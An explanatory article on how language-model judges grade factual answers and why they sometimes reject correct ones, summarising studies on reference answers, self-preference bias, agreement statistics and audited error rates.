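# AI judges that mark correct answers wrong because their own beliefs are mistaken

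## How a language model grades a factual answer

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (the judge) grades the output of another (the candidate). Developers use judges because human experts are slow and expensive, and simpler programs make crude mistakes. A program that requires an exact match costs almost nothing, but it rejects "The capital is Vienna" when the answer key is "Vienna".

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using language models as judges. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with one another in 81%. But the votes recorded which answer people preferred, and a judge can match human preferences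 closely while being wrong about a fact.

A judge can reject a correct answer because it contradicts the judge's own mistaken belief. Whether this happens depends on what information the judge is given and on the source of the answer it treats as correct.

### What a judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe grading as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

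(Y, E, F) = Judge(T, C, X, R)

The judge receives a text prompt containing the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference. It writes back a result, an explanation and feedback on how to improve the item. For a factual question, the item is the question together with the candidate's answer, the criterion is correctness, and the result is usually a single word. The prompt typically asks for a short explanation first and then a verdict in a fixed format, which a program can extract.

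A language model's judgment can be a score (for example from 1 to 10), a yes/no answer, a choice between two options or a selection from a longer list, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). For factual questions, the main division is between single and pairwise grading. In single grading the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or marks it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

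A pairwise verdict only ranks two answers, so the winner may still be false. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, so they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Single grading has no order problem, but its scores may shift more when developers change the judge model.

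The optional input R matters more for factual accuracy. R is a reference answer, which someone puts in the judge's prompt as the standard of correctness. In reference-free grading, the judge sees only the question and the candidate's answer, so it has to supply the standard itself. Li and colleagues note that this method gives poor evaluations in domains where the judge lacks relevant knowledge.

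Reference-based grading turns a question of fact into a comparison of two texts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer and c the candidate's answer. "Correct" here means "in agreement with r", so a judge needs no knowledge of chemistry to see that two answers name the same element.

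Judges sometimes issue a reference override, a verdict based on their own belief rather than the reference answer they were told to apply. *Task Matters* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, refused to accept an output as correct when it was right according to the material supplied for the task but false in the real world. Even when the judge's belief is true, such an override is a grading error, because the judge was told to compare the output with the reference.

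### Parametric knowledge and why it can be false

Parametric knowledge is what a model holds in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, as opposed to what it is shown in the prompt. When researchers speak of a model's "beliefs", they often mean the answers it gives when asked a question directly, with no supporting material. These answers can be false.

Some facts appear so rarely in the training text that the model never learns them reliably, but it may still produce a plausible name or date when asked. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have strong associations with widely known people and weaker or less certain ones with obscure people, which would probably affect how firmly a judge holds to its own answer.

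Some errors are common in the text a model learns from. Many people have written, wrongly, that the colour red enrages bulls, and a model trained on their writing may repeat the claim. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures whether models repeat such human falsehoods. A judge with this kind of misconception could penalise a correct answer.

Facts can change after a model is trained. Its weights contain nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The latest cutoff that any provider reported for the models in *BlindToChange* (2026), a benchmark about people whose status has changed, was January 2026. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) examines the same problem in law. The correct answers to its case questions depend on statutory amendments that were made after the models' cutoff and altered rights, deadlines, thresholds or amounts. A model that knows only the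 old text can give an outdated answer.

### One question through a reference-free judge

Myriam Spiteri Debono succeeded George Vella as president of Malta in 2024. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes the change in a table of facts that are new to some language models.

Suppose that a judge's training data end in 2023 and that it grades without a reference or a search tool. The question is "Who is the current President of Malta?", and a newer model correctly answers "Myriam Spiteri Debono". The judge compares this answer with the name it learned in training, George Vella, and marks it incorrect because the names differ. The judge makes the comparison properly but uses an outdated standard, and its written explanation may convince a reader who is also unaware of the change.

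If the candidate is an older model that answers "George Vella", the judge would recall the same name and mark the answer correct. The same outdated belief would then produce the opposite error. In a pairwise comparison of the two answers, the judge would choose Vella over Spiteri Debono and so make both errors at once.

Setting the verdict against the truth gives four possible outcomes:

| | Answer is correct (Spiteri Debono) | Answer is incorrect (Vella) |
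|---|---|---|
| **Judge marks it correct** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Judge marks it incorrect** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A false rejection is a correct answer marked incorrect, and a false acceptance is an incorrect answer marked correct. The literature has no standard names for these errors. Many papers call a false rejection a "false negative" because they treat "correct" as the positive result. Papers on error detection call it a "false positive" because their positive result is a flagged error.

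### Measuring agreement with human graders

To fill in such a table, researchers need grades from a source other than the judge, usually human graders. In *VADE* (2026), a paper on generating tasks from professional sources, two reviewers, one with a background in finance and the other in law, graded 60 answers without seeing the judge's rulings. The judge had passed 30 of these answers and failed 30.

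| | Reviewer passed | Reviewer failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Judge failed** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 29 | 31 | 60 |

If the reviewers were right throughout, the judge made five false rejections and six false acceptances. It agreed with them on 49 of 60 answers, or 81.7%. But two graders who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) gives the formula:

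kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. The judge passed 30 of 60 answers and the reviewers passed 29, so by chance both would pass an answer with probability 30/60 × 29/60, about 0.242, and both would fail it with probability 30/60 × 31/60, about 0.258. These add up to Pe = 0.5, so kappa is (0.817 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

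Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers get the same verdict. *VADE* also compares rulings on the 632 items that made up the 60 answers. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the items, but kappa was only 0.77 because the reviewers passed 581 of them. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with the reviewers 91.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

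Human graders do not agree perfectly with each other either. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on automated survey writing, the average kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.65 between the AI judge and human experts and 0.70 between pairs of experts. Kappa was about 0 when random ratings replaced the judge's.

Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly false rejections or false acceptances, which matters when the judge has mistaken beliefs. A judge with five false rejections and six false acceptances gets the same kappa as one with six and five, and swapping the two counts leaves kappa unchanged even when they are far apart. Readers therefore need both counts, and they need to know the total each is divided by. In the 60 answers above, one rejection in six was false, but the share of correct answers that the judge rejects also depends on how many answers it passes overall.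 If the same proportions of passes and rejections were wrong across 1,000 answers, a judge that passed 900 would reject about 2% of the correct ones, while a judge that passed 100 would reject about 65% of them.

### Rejections with other causes

A false rejection does not by itself show that the judge held a false belief. Judges also reject correct answers for being incomplete or in the wrong format, or because the grading rule is strict. In *VADE*, an answer passes only if every item in it passes, so one disputed item can make an otherwise good answer fail. This is why agreement was much lower on whole answers than on individual items.

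The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, erred mostly by being too strict. It agreed with human evaluators on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The paper attributes this imbalance to the official reference answers, which were often brief. The judge penalised answers that gave more specific detail than the reference, so the imbalance need not mean that it had mistaken beliefs about Korean law.

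The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The paper also describes a question about metal fatigue whose reference answer assumes a maximum of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice. A judge that follows such a key will reject good answers, no matter how much physics it knows.

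One way to separate these causes is to ask the judge the original question without showing it a candidate answer. If it answers George Vella, it probably rejected Spiteri Debono because of a mistaken belief, whereas an answer of Spiteri Debono suggests another cause. The test is imperfect because a model's grades do not always match the answer it would give without a candidate.

### The judge's own answer as a reference

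In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that AI judges misgraded answers to some mathematics and reasoning questions because they could not solve the questions themselves. The judges also misgraded answers to some questions that they could solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when it answered alone. As a judge, it was given candidate answers of $115 and $295. It calculated the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and marked the second answer correct.

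Their first remedy was to tell the judge to solve the problem itself before grading. This helped, but the judge often copied the candidate's mistake into its own solution. They then split the task into two prompts. In the first, the judge answered the question without seeing any candidate's answer. In the second, it graded with its own answer as the reference. They called this reference-guided grading. It relies on a self-generated reference, which is a reference answer that the judge writes and nobody checks.

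GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, which made 20 judgements per method. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of them with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it solved the problem first, and in 3 when it was given its own answer as the reference. The test was small, and it did not measure how often GPT-4 rejected correct answers.

The method helps when a judge can answer the question correctly on its own but is misled by the answer it is grading. It cannot supply a fact the judge lacks, and in later experiments self-generated references failed where the judge was wrong. For the question about Malta, the judge with the 2023 cutoff would write "George Vella" as its reference, and the second prompt would then tell it to grade Spiteri Debono's name against that reference.

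## Grading compared with the judge's own answers to the same questions

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2025, examined the reference answers that Zheng and colleagues took from GPT-4 for 40 of their mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One question was to find the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula but wrote +3 where it needed −3, so it got an area of 0 and concluded that the points lie on a straight line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that followed this reference would reject every correct answer.

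Krumdick and colleagues asked whether a judge can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. They had each model answer every question and then grade other answers to the same questions, so that they could sort its verdicts by whether it had answered the question correctly.

### The questions and the human grades

The team corrected the 15 faulty references and kept all 40 questions. They added BFF-Bench, a new set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-question conversations. In one conversation, the first question asks how the accounting standard IFRS 16 treats short leases and leases of cheap assets. The second describes a company that leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and asks what its accounts should show for 2023. The standard lets the company spread the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500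 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it must record the remaining $4,875 as owed. The arithmetic is simple, but a model that does not know the rule may well choose a different treatment.

Analysts at a financial services company wrote these questions and their reference answers, and checked each answer at least twice. Six models then answered all 200 questions: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Yi 1.5 34B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o scored highest on the finance questions, with 68% correct, compared with 46% for Llama and 35% for Gemma. Llama scored highest on the mathematics and reasoning questions, with 85% correct, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

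Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They had the reference answer, could consult other sources except chatbots, and marked an answer "incorrect" if any part of it was wrong. All three gave the same grade in 54% of cases. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases that had no majority or a majority of "not sure". One was GPT-4o's answer to the second question in a conversation about two kinds of pension plan, which got one "correct" and two "not sure". Dropping these cases makes the human grades more reliable, but the judges were not tested on the answers that people found hardest to grade.

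For single grading, 1,036 answers remained. For pairwise grading, the team formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

### Agreement when the judge knew the answer and when it did not

Five of the six models served as judges. The team left out Gemma because it did not keep to the verdict format. Each judge reasoned in writing before its verdict and graded everything five times, and the majority verdict counted. In pairwise grading it saw each pair in both orders, and a change of mind counted as a tie. The researchers varied only the reference:

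| Condition | Reference in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|
| None | No reference |
| Self | The judge's own answer, unchecked |
| Human | The checked, human-written answer |
| Wrong | The human answer, edited by a person so that its conclusion is false |
| Random | The human answer to a different question |

GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators on the pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as follows:

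| GPT-4o judging pairs | None | Self | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions it had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

On questions GPT-4o could answer, its agreement with people was only slightly higher when it graded with a human reference than with its own answer as the reference. On questions it had got wrong, its agreement was poor without a reference and worse with its own answer. A human reference raised agreement on these questions almost to its level on the questions GPT-4o could answer.

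Single grading gave a similar picture. These are the kappas for all five judges, again split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly:

| Judge | Correct: None | Correct: Self | Correct: Human | Incorrect: None | Incorrect: Self | Incorrect: Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
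| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

On questions it had got wrong, Phi-4 graded hardly better than chance. With its own answer as the reference, the 95% interval for its kappa was −0.08 to 0.14, where zero means chance-level agreement. Yi is a partial exception to the pattern of judges grading worse on questions they got wrong, because without a reference it graded badly whether or not it knew the answer. When the team repeated the test with prompts written from scratch, GPT-4o's kappas on the questions it had got wrong were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67.

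With a human reference, GPT-4o appears to grade better on questions it got wrong (kappa 0.81) than on those it got right (0.59). This is likely because kappa falls when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict, and other models probably also did well on the questions GPT-4o could answer. F1, which measures agreement without correcting for chance, is almost the same for the two groups, at 0.84 and 0.86.

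A weak judge with a good reference can outperform a strong judge without one. When grading single answers, across all questions, Qwen, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no references and 0.52 with its own answers as references. On pairs, Qwen's F1 of 0.85 was slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.82 with no references and slightly lower than its 0.86 with its own.

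All five judges date from 2024, and current models would probably answer more of these questions correctly. That would raise average agreement even if judges remained just as unreliable on the questions they got wrong. Krumdick and colleagues warn that averages can hide this problem, especially when a judge does well on the benchmark.

### How far the judge's own mistakes explain the drop

One possible explanation for the drop from 0.78 to 0.30 is that GPT-4o held false beliefs and marked down answers that contradicted them. The experiment supports part of this explanation.

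Kappa combines false rejections and false acceptances into one number, and in pairwise grading it also counts ties against the judge. So you can't tell from a pairwise kappa of 0.30 how many correct answers GPT-4o would have marked wrong if it had graded each one alone. The researchers did calculate separate rates for the two errors in single grading, but they split these by the type of reference and by whose answer was being graded, not by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

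Question difficulty explains at most a small part of the drop, the gap between 0.83 and 0.92 that remains when the judge is given a human reference. A question that GPT-4o gets wrong is probably hard for other models too, and their mistakes on it may be harder to spot, so a judge could grade badly without holding any false belief. But the human reference raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 with the same judge, questions and candid ​ates' answers, which would not have happened if the answers had been too subtle to grade.

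A human reference gives the judge the correct answer whether it held a firm false belief or had no idea, so it does not distinguish the two cases. The effect of giving the judge its own wrong answer is more informative. When GPT-4o's own wrong answer was used as the reference, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. This suggests that GPT-4o did not always follow its own answer when it had no reference, because adding that answer to the prompt should otherwise have changed little. The evidence is thin, though, since F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.54 with overlapping margins of error. In single grading, Llama and Qwen did slightly better with their own wrong answers than with no reference, perhaps because a wrong reference still helps a judge reject other wrong answers, which are common on hard questions.

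A more awkward problem is that the annotators graded from the same reference that the judge received. They were told to note any errors in it but to grade as if it were correct. If a reference is wrong and GPT-4o's answer is right, the annotators would mark the answer incorrect, and the question would count as one GPT-4o "got wrong". As a judge, GPT-4o would then disagree with the annotators if it had no reference and agree with them if it had the faulty one. Faulty references would therefore produce the pattern in the table, and the human-reference condition cannot rule them out.

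The repeated checks make it unlikely that faulty references explain most of the gap, but they missed some errors. One published reference, on a loan-to-value ratio, uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000. Its second part gives 33.24% for a division that comes to 33.26%. Both errors disappear when the answers are rounded. Having experts grade the same answers without seeing the references would be a stronger test.

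### Wrong references and references written by a model

In the Wrong condition, where judges were given a false reference, they accepted few incorrect answers on average but rejected correct ones at a very high rate. A reference taken at random from another question did not have this effect. A judge can apparently tell that an answer about leases is irrelevant to a question about bonds, but a nearly correct reference misleads it. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that such a reference is worse than an unrelated one or none at all. The judges still accepted some answers that contradicted a false reference, mostly by mistake, although GPT-4o deliberately overrode the reference several times.

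When the references were GPT-4o answers that human graders had found correct, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared, so a reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. This result also slightly weakens the objection about shared references, because it shows that a judge can agree with the annotators without having read the same wording.

Using a reference takes more than matching text. The team tried simple programs that picked whichever answer in a pair was closer to the human reference. The best one compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning and reached a kappa of 0.35, while the best one that counted shared words reached 0.28. Every language-model judge given the same references did better. Reward models, which are trained to score answer quality and were given no reference, reached at most 0.44.

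### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge with a false belief is likely to accept its own answer when that answer states the belief. Researchers call judges' tendency to overrate their own answers self-preference. In all five conditions of *No Free Labels*, the judges on average accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. The gap was widest when they had no reference or used their own answers as references. The second result is expected, because the judge is comparing its answer with itself. Human references reduced both the errors and the gap.

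Such a gap may reflect ignorance rather than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that tests of self-preference use cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, so the questions are ones the judge finds hard. It proposes comparing how readily a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how readily it accepts similarly wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Only the excess acceptance of its own answers counts as self-preference, and the rest is attributed to uncertainty about the question. According to the literature review in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to such uncertainty.

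Some self-preference seems to remain after these controls. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from models of similar quality. The bias weakened in some cases but never disappeared. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, eight judges ranked their own and one another's answers. Each placed its own answer higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The answer's quality cannot explain this difference, because the judges were ranking the same answer. A mistaken belief still could, since a judge that wrongly believes a treatment works will rank an answer recommending it higher than better-informed judges would.

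Giving the judge a correct reference answer should remove the part of the bias that comes from missing knowledge, and in Krumdick and colleagues' results it removed much of the gap. But favouritism towards a familiar style could persist even when the judge has the right answer.

### The same question on other datasets

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models that answer well also judge well. Tan and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the two abilities, while Zeng and colleagues argued that a model with one does not necessarily have the other. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that both groups had compared only averages over whole datasets.

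Models that answer questions more accurately overall also tend to be more accurate judges. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found correlations between answering accuracy and judging accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 0.90 in programming. But this may be because larger models are generally more capable. Finding out whether a judge needs to know the answer to a particular question requires comparing its own answer with its verdict, question by question.

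Lin and colleagues compared judges' grading with their own answers to the same questions, using 11 judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families. The questions came from seven datasets, divided into 21 tasks of 100 questions each. Fourteen tasks came from MMLU Pro, a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU, and three from sets of school mathematics problems. In the other four, the judge had to choose between two chatbot replies, and the correct choice was the reply people had preferred, so these tasks provide little evidence about how judges grade factual answers. Three weaker models supplied the candidate answers. The judges graded one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and were instructed to solve the question first.

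The main measure was F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On MMLU Pro, the judges' F1 was between 86% and 91% on questions they had answered correctly, and between 33% and 55% on the others. The F1 of the largest judge, Llama 3.1 405B, fell from 89% to 33%.

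Most of this fall could come from the mix of correct and incorrect answers, so it may be weaker support for the findings on finance questions than it seems. If a judge marks every answer correct, its recall is 100% and its precision is the share of answers that are correct. Its F1 is therefore 89% when 80% of the answers are correct, but 33% when only 20% are. Such a judge could have produced Llama's figures if the candidates did much worse on the questions Llama got wrong, as weaker models would be expected to. The mix of answers is also a more plausible explanation than skill for why the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest F1 on questions it had got wrong. A small model fails some easy questions, and the candidates would have answered many of those correctly. The pairs in *No Free Labels* avoid this problem because each contains exactly one correct answer.

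Lin and colleagues saw the difficulty and split the data again, by whether the candidate was right. To see what the split can reveal, imagine a judge that does nothing but compare the candidate's answer with its own:

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's own answer is correct** | Accepts, rightly | Rejects, rightly |
| **Judge's own answer is incorrect** | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, rightly, unless both made the same mistake |

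The real judges, by contrast, graded most accurately when the candidate was correct, even on questions they had got wrong themselves, so they often accepted a correct answer that they had failed to find. They did much worse when the candidate was incorrect, even on questions they had answered correctly. They leaned towards marking answers correct. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. This means they wrongly accepted 11 to 22 more answers per 100 than they wrongly rejected.

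A judge with a false belief therefore does not always reject a correct answer. Reading a candidate's worked solution may lead the judge to accept it, whether the solution is right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues had noticed a harmful form of this, in which GPT-4 copied candidates' mistakes into its own solutions.

### Measuring the link question by question

To measure how closely judging depends on knowing, Lin and colleagues recorded three facts for every graded answer: whether the judge had answered the question correctly (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the candidate was correct (A). Each takes the value 1 or 0. They then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how far G and J go together after removing the linear influence of A:

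r(G,J|A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

Here r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and the same notation applies to the other pairs. On the three datasets in the main analysis, 25 of the 33 results were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU Pro, the results ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The paper concludes that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

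That conclusion is too strong, because even a judge that always followed its own answers would not reach a correlation of 1. It would still correctly reject many incorrect answers to questions it had also answered incorrectly, as in the lower right corner of the table. The paper's second experiment, in which the judge received its own answer as the reference, provides a fairer comparison. There, the correlations on MMLU Pro rose to between 0.41 and 0.59. Compared with those values, correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 show a weak but real link.

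Judges also make mistakes on questions they can answer. *S2J* (2025) tested generative reward models, which are language models trained to write an assessment before giving a verdict, and found that they misjudged answers to 14–37% of the problems they could solve. It attributes these errors to models solving problems less well when judging than when answering.

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference makes it use what it knows when grading. When Lin and colleagues tried this on MMLU Pro, judges became far better at catching incorrect answers to questions they could answer themselves, and scores on those questions rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. But the judges got worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, which the researchers attribute to judges penalising correct answers that contradicted their own mistaken ones. Overall, the method helped on MMLU Pro only when a judge could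 answer more than half of the questions itself, and the researchers expect this threshold to differ elsewhere.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their headline results suggest. When a judge grades single answers without a reference, it can accept most of them, so many correct answers pass even when the judge doesn't know the right answer. A pairwise comparison makes it choose between answers, and a self-generated reference makes it grade against its own answer. False rejections become more likely when the grading procedure makes the judge rely on its own answer and that answer is wrong.

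### What a reference costs and where it falls short

*No Free Labels* addresses this problem by giving the judge a reference answer that someone has checked. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour of expert work to create, or roughly 160 hours for the set of 160. This work is done only once per question, however, and the same 160 references were used to grade 960 answers from six models.

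Krumdick and colleagues suggest that checking a model's answer may take less work than writing one, since correct references from GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so an expert could have approved about two-thirds of its answers and would have had to correct or rewrite the rest. The questions it got wrong are the hard ones, where a correct reference helps most. Krumdick and colleagues also caution that using a judge's own answers as references increases its self-preference, which is a reason to take the draft answers from a different model.

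Giving the judge a reference answer works best when answers are short and unambiguous. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on exam questions, gave GPT-5 the official answers. On questions whose answer is a whole number, it compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a program. The two agreed in 99.31% of 70,431 cases, while GPT-5 was more lenient in 0.50% and stricter in 0.19%. The comparison covers only the 74% of responses in which the program could find a final answer, so it leaves out those with the least orderly format.

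Agreement is lower when an answer can be partly right. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the reference answers, each graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They gave the same grade to 68.7% of the answers, or 83.9% if "correct" and "incomplete" count as one grade. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how complete an answer has to be, which can't be determined from the reference answer alone.

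Even a correct reference solution may not be enough for a judge to grade long arguments accurately. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had language models grade proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with a verified solution, the marking scheme and a sample evaluation in the prompt. Two of the graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, consistently inflated scores, by a factor of up to 22. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which used solutions written by students, a judge sometimes identified the key error but still gave too high a score, applying the marking scheme less strictly than the experts did.

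These mistakes favour the candidate, but a correct reference can also cause false rejections. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that comparison with a reference can miss correct answers that are less specific or that give only some of the valid answers. If the reference gives a date of birth as 12 March 1901 and the candidate answers "1901", a strict judge may fail it. If a question asks for a novel by some author and the reference lists only the most famous one, the judge may also fail a candidate that names another. A judge that knows the author's other books could recognise the answer as correct, but its instructions are to go by the reference.

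## How often judges reject correct answers

Judges reject some correct answers even when they have a correct reference. In audits by several research teams, these false rejections made up about 1% to 11% of all verdicts. The teams disagree about whether judges more often reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones.

### Which way judges err

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Two candidate models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning, so each judge had 64,824 answers to grade. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. A program then checked the judge's verdict by comparing the candidate's final answer with the answer key.

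The three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, gave the right verdict 89–90% of the time when they replied with a single word. About 60–65% of their errors were false acceptances. The rest, about 4% of all verdicts, were false rejections. Since about two-thirds of the answers were correct, the judges rejected roughly 6% of the correct answers and accepted about a fifth of the incorrect ones.

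The false rejections clustered on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on general reasoning, especially WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Laddha and colleagues attribute the rejections on MATH to unusual notation and derivations. They say the judges rejected correct answers on TruthfulQA because they misread how those answers depended on context, although the benchmark's focus on misconceptions might suggest mistaken beliefs. The judges were also given the reference answer, so a mistaken belief could have caused a rejection only if it overrode that answer.

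Some of these errors may come from the program that labelled the answers rather than from the judges. All three judges scored between 87.8% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and between 79.4% and 79.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. The judges only had to compare the candidate's choice with the key, so it would be odd for all three to fail equally often. Mislabelled answers would lower every judge's score by the same amount. Laddha and colleagues found that the top judges share most of their mistakes, and they acknowledge that the program may mislabel a small fraction of mathematical answers.

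The wording of a judge's instructions can also make it reject more correct answers or accept more incorrect ones, even though it doesn't change what the model knows. When a prompt told Phi-4-mini to act as a highly critical academic reviewer and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76% because it second-guessed correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 77% when told to act as a supportive teacher, because it accepted more incorrect answers.

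*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite balance with older models. Its judges graded answers to 400 trivia questions, using a list of acceptable answers to each. The judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances. The results may differ because trivia answers are short and contain no plausible reasoning that could persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, but the two studies also used different models and candidates. Many of the judges sometimes misgraded even an answer that matched a reference word for word, so differences in wording cannot explain all of their errors.

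### Errors on questions where the judge has no prior belief

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) counts judges' errors on a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can recall what a user told it in earlier conversations, with questions such as "What do I like about my job?". People wrote the user's side of these conversations for the benchmark, so a judge is very unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Mistaken beliefs about the world are therefore almost certainly not the cause of false rejections here.

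POLLUX, a model trained to judge Russian text, graded the Russian version, and DeepSeek-R1 graded an English translation. Both had the reference answers and chose between four labels: wrong, incomplete, correct, and correct with unsupported extra detail. The first two counted as failures. A linguist then sorted the verdicts that differed from human grades:

| Judge's error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
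|---|---|---|
| Called a correct answer incomplete | 19 | 9 |
| Called a correct answer wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Called a correct answer with extra detail incomplete | 13 | 1 |
| Called a correct answer with extra detail wrong | 3 | 0 |
| **All false rejections** | **37** | **11** |
| **All false acceptances** | **21** | **36** |

Both judges called correct answers incomplete about nine times as often as they called them wrong. This suggests that most of the false rejections came from an overly strict standard of completeness, because a judge that believed a different answer would be more likely to call the candidate's answer wrong. The four labels show this difference, which a plain pass or fail grade would not. POLLUX tended to be too strict and DeepSeek-R1 too lenient, although they graded in different languages.

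The rate of false rejections can depend as much on the dataset as on the judge. *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, had people check verdicts on two memory benchmarks. On LongMemEval, false rejections and false acceptances were about equally common. On LoCoMo, the checkers overturned 294 of 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of those were false rejections. Some of the rejected answers gave the right information in a different form. Others gave the right answer but added a caution, such as that no exact date was available, and the judge ignored the part that was right.

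As shares of all verdicts, the errors in these audits and in the study of Korean statutes compare as follows:

| Audit | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues, three best judges | about 4% | 6–7% |
| Shevtsova and colleagues, POLLUX | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Shevtsova and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| *LazyMem*, LoCoMo questions | 7.8% | under 0.1% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 10.8% | 0.9% |

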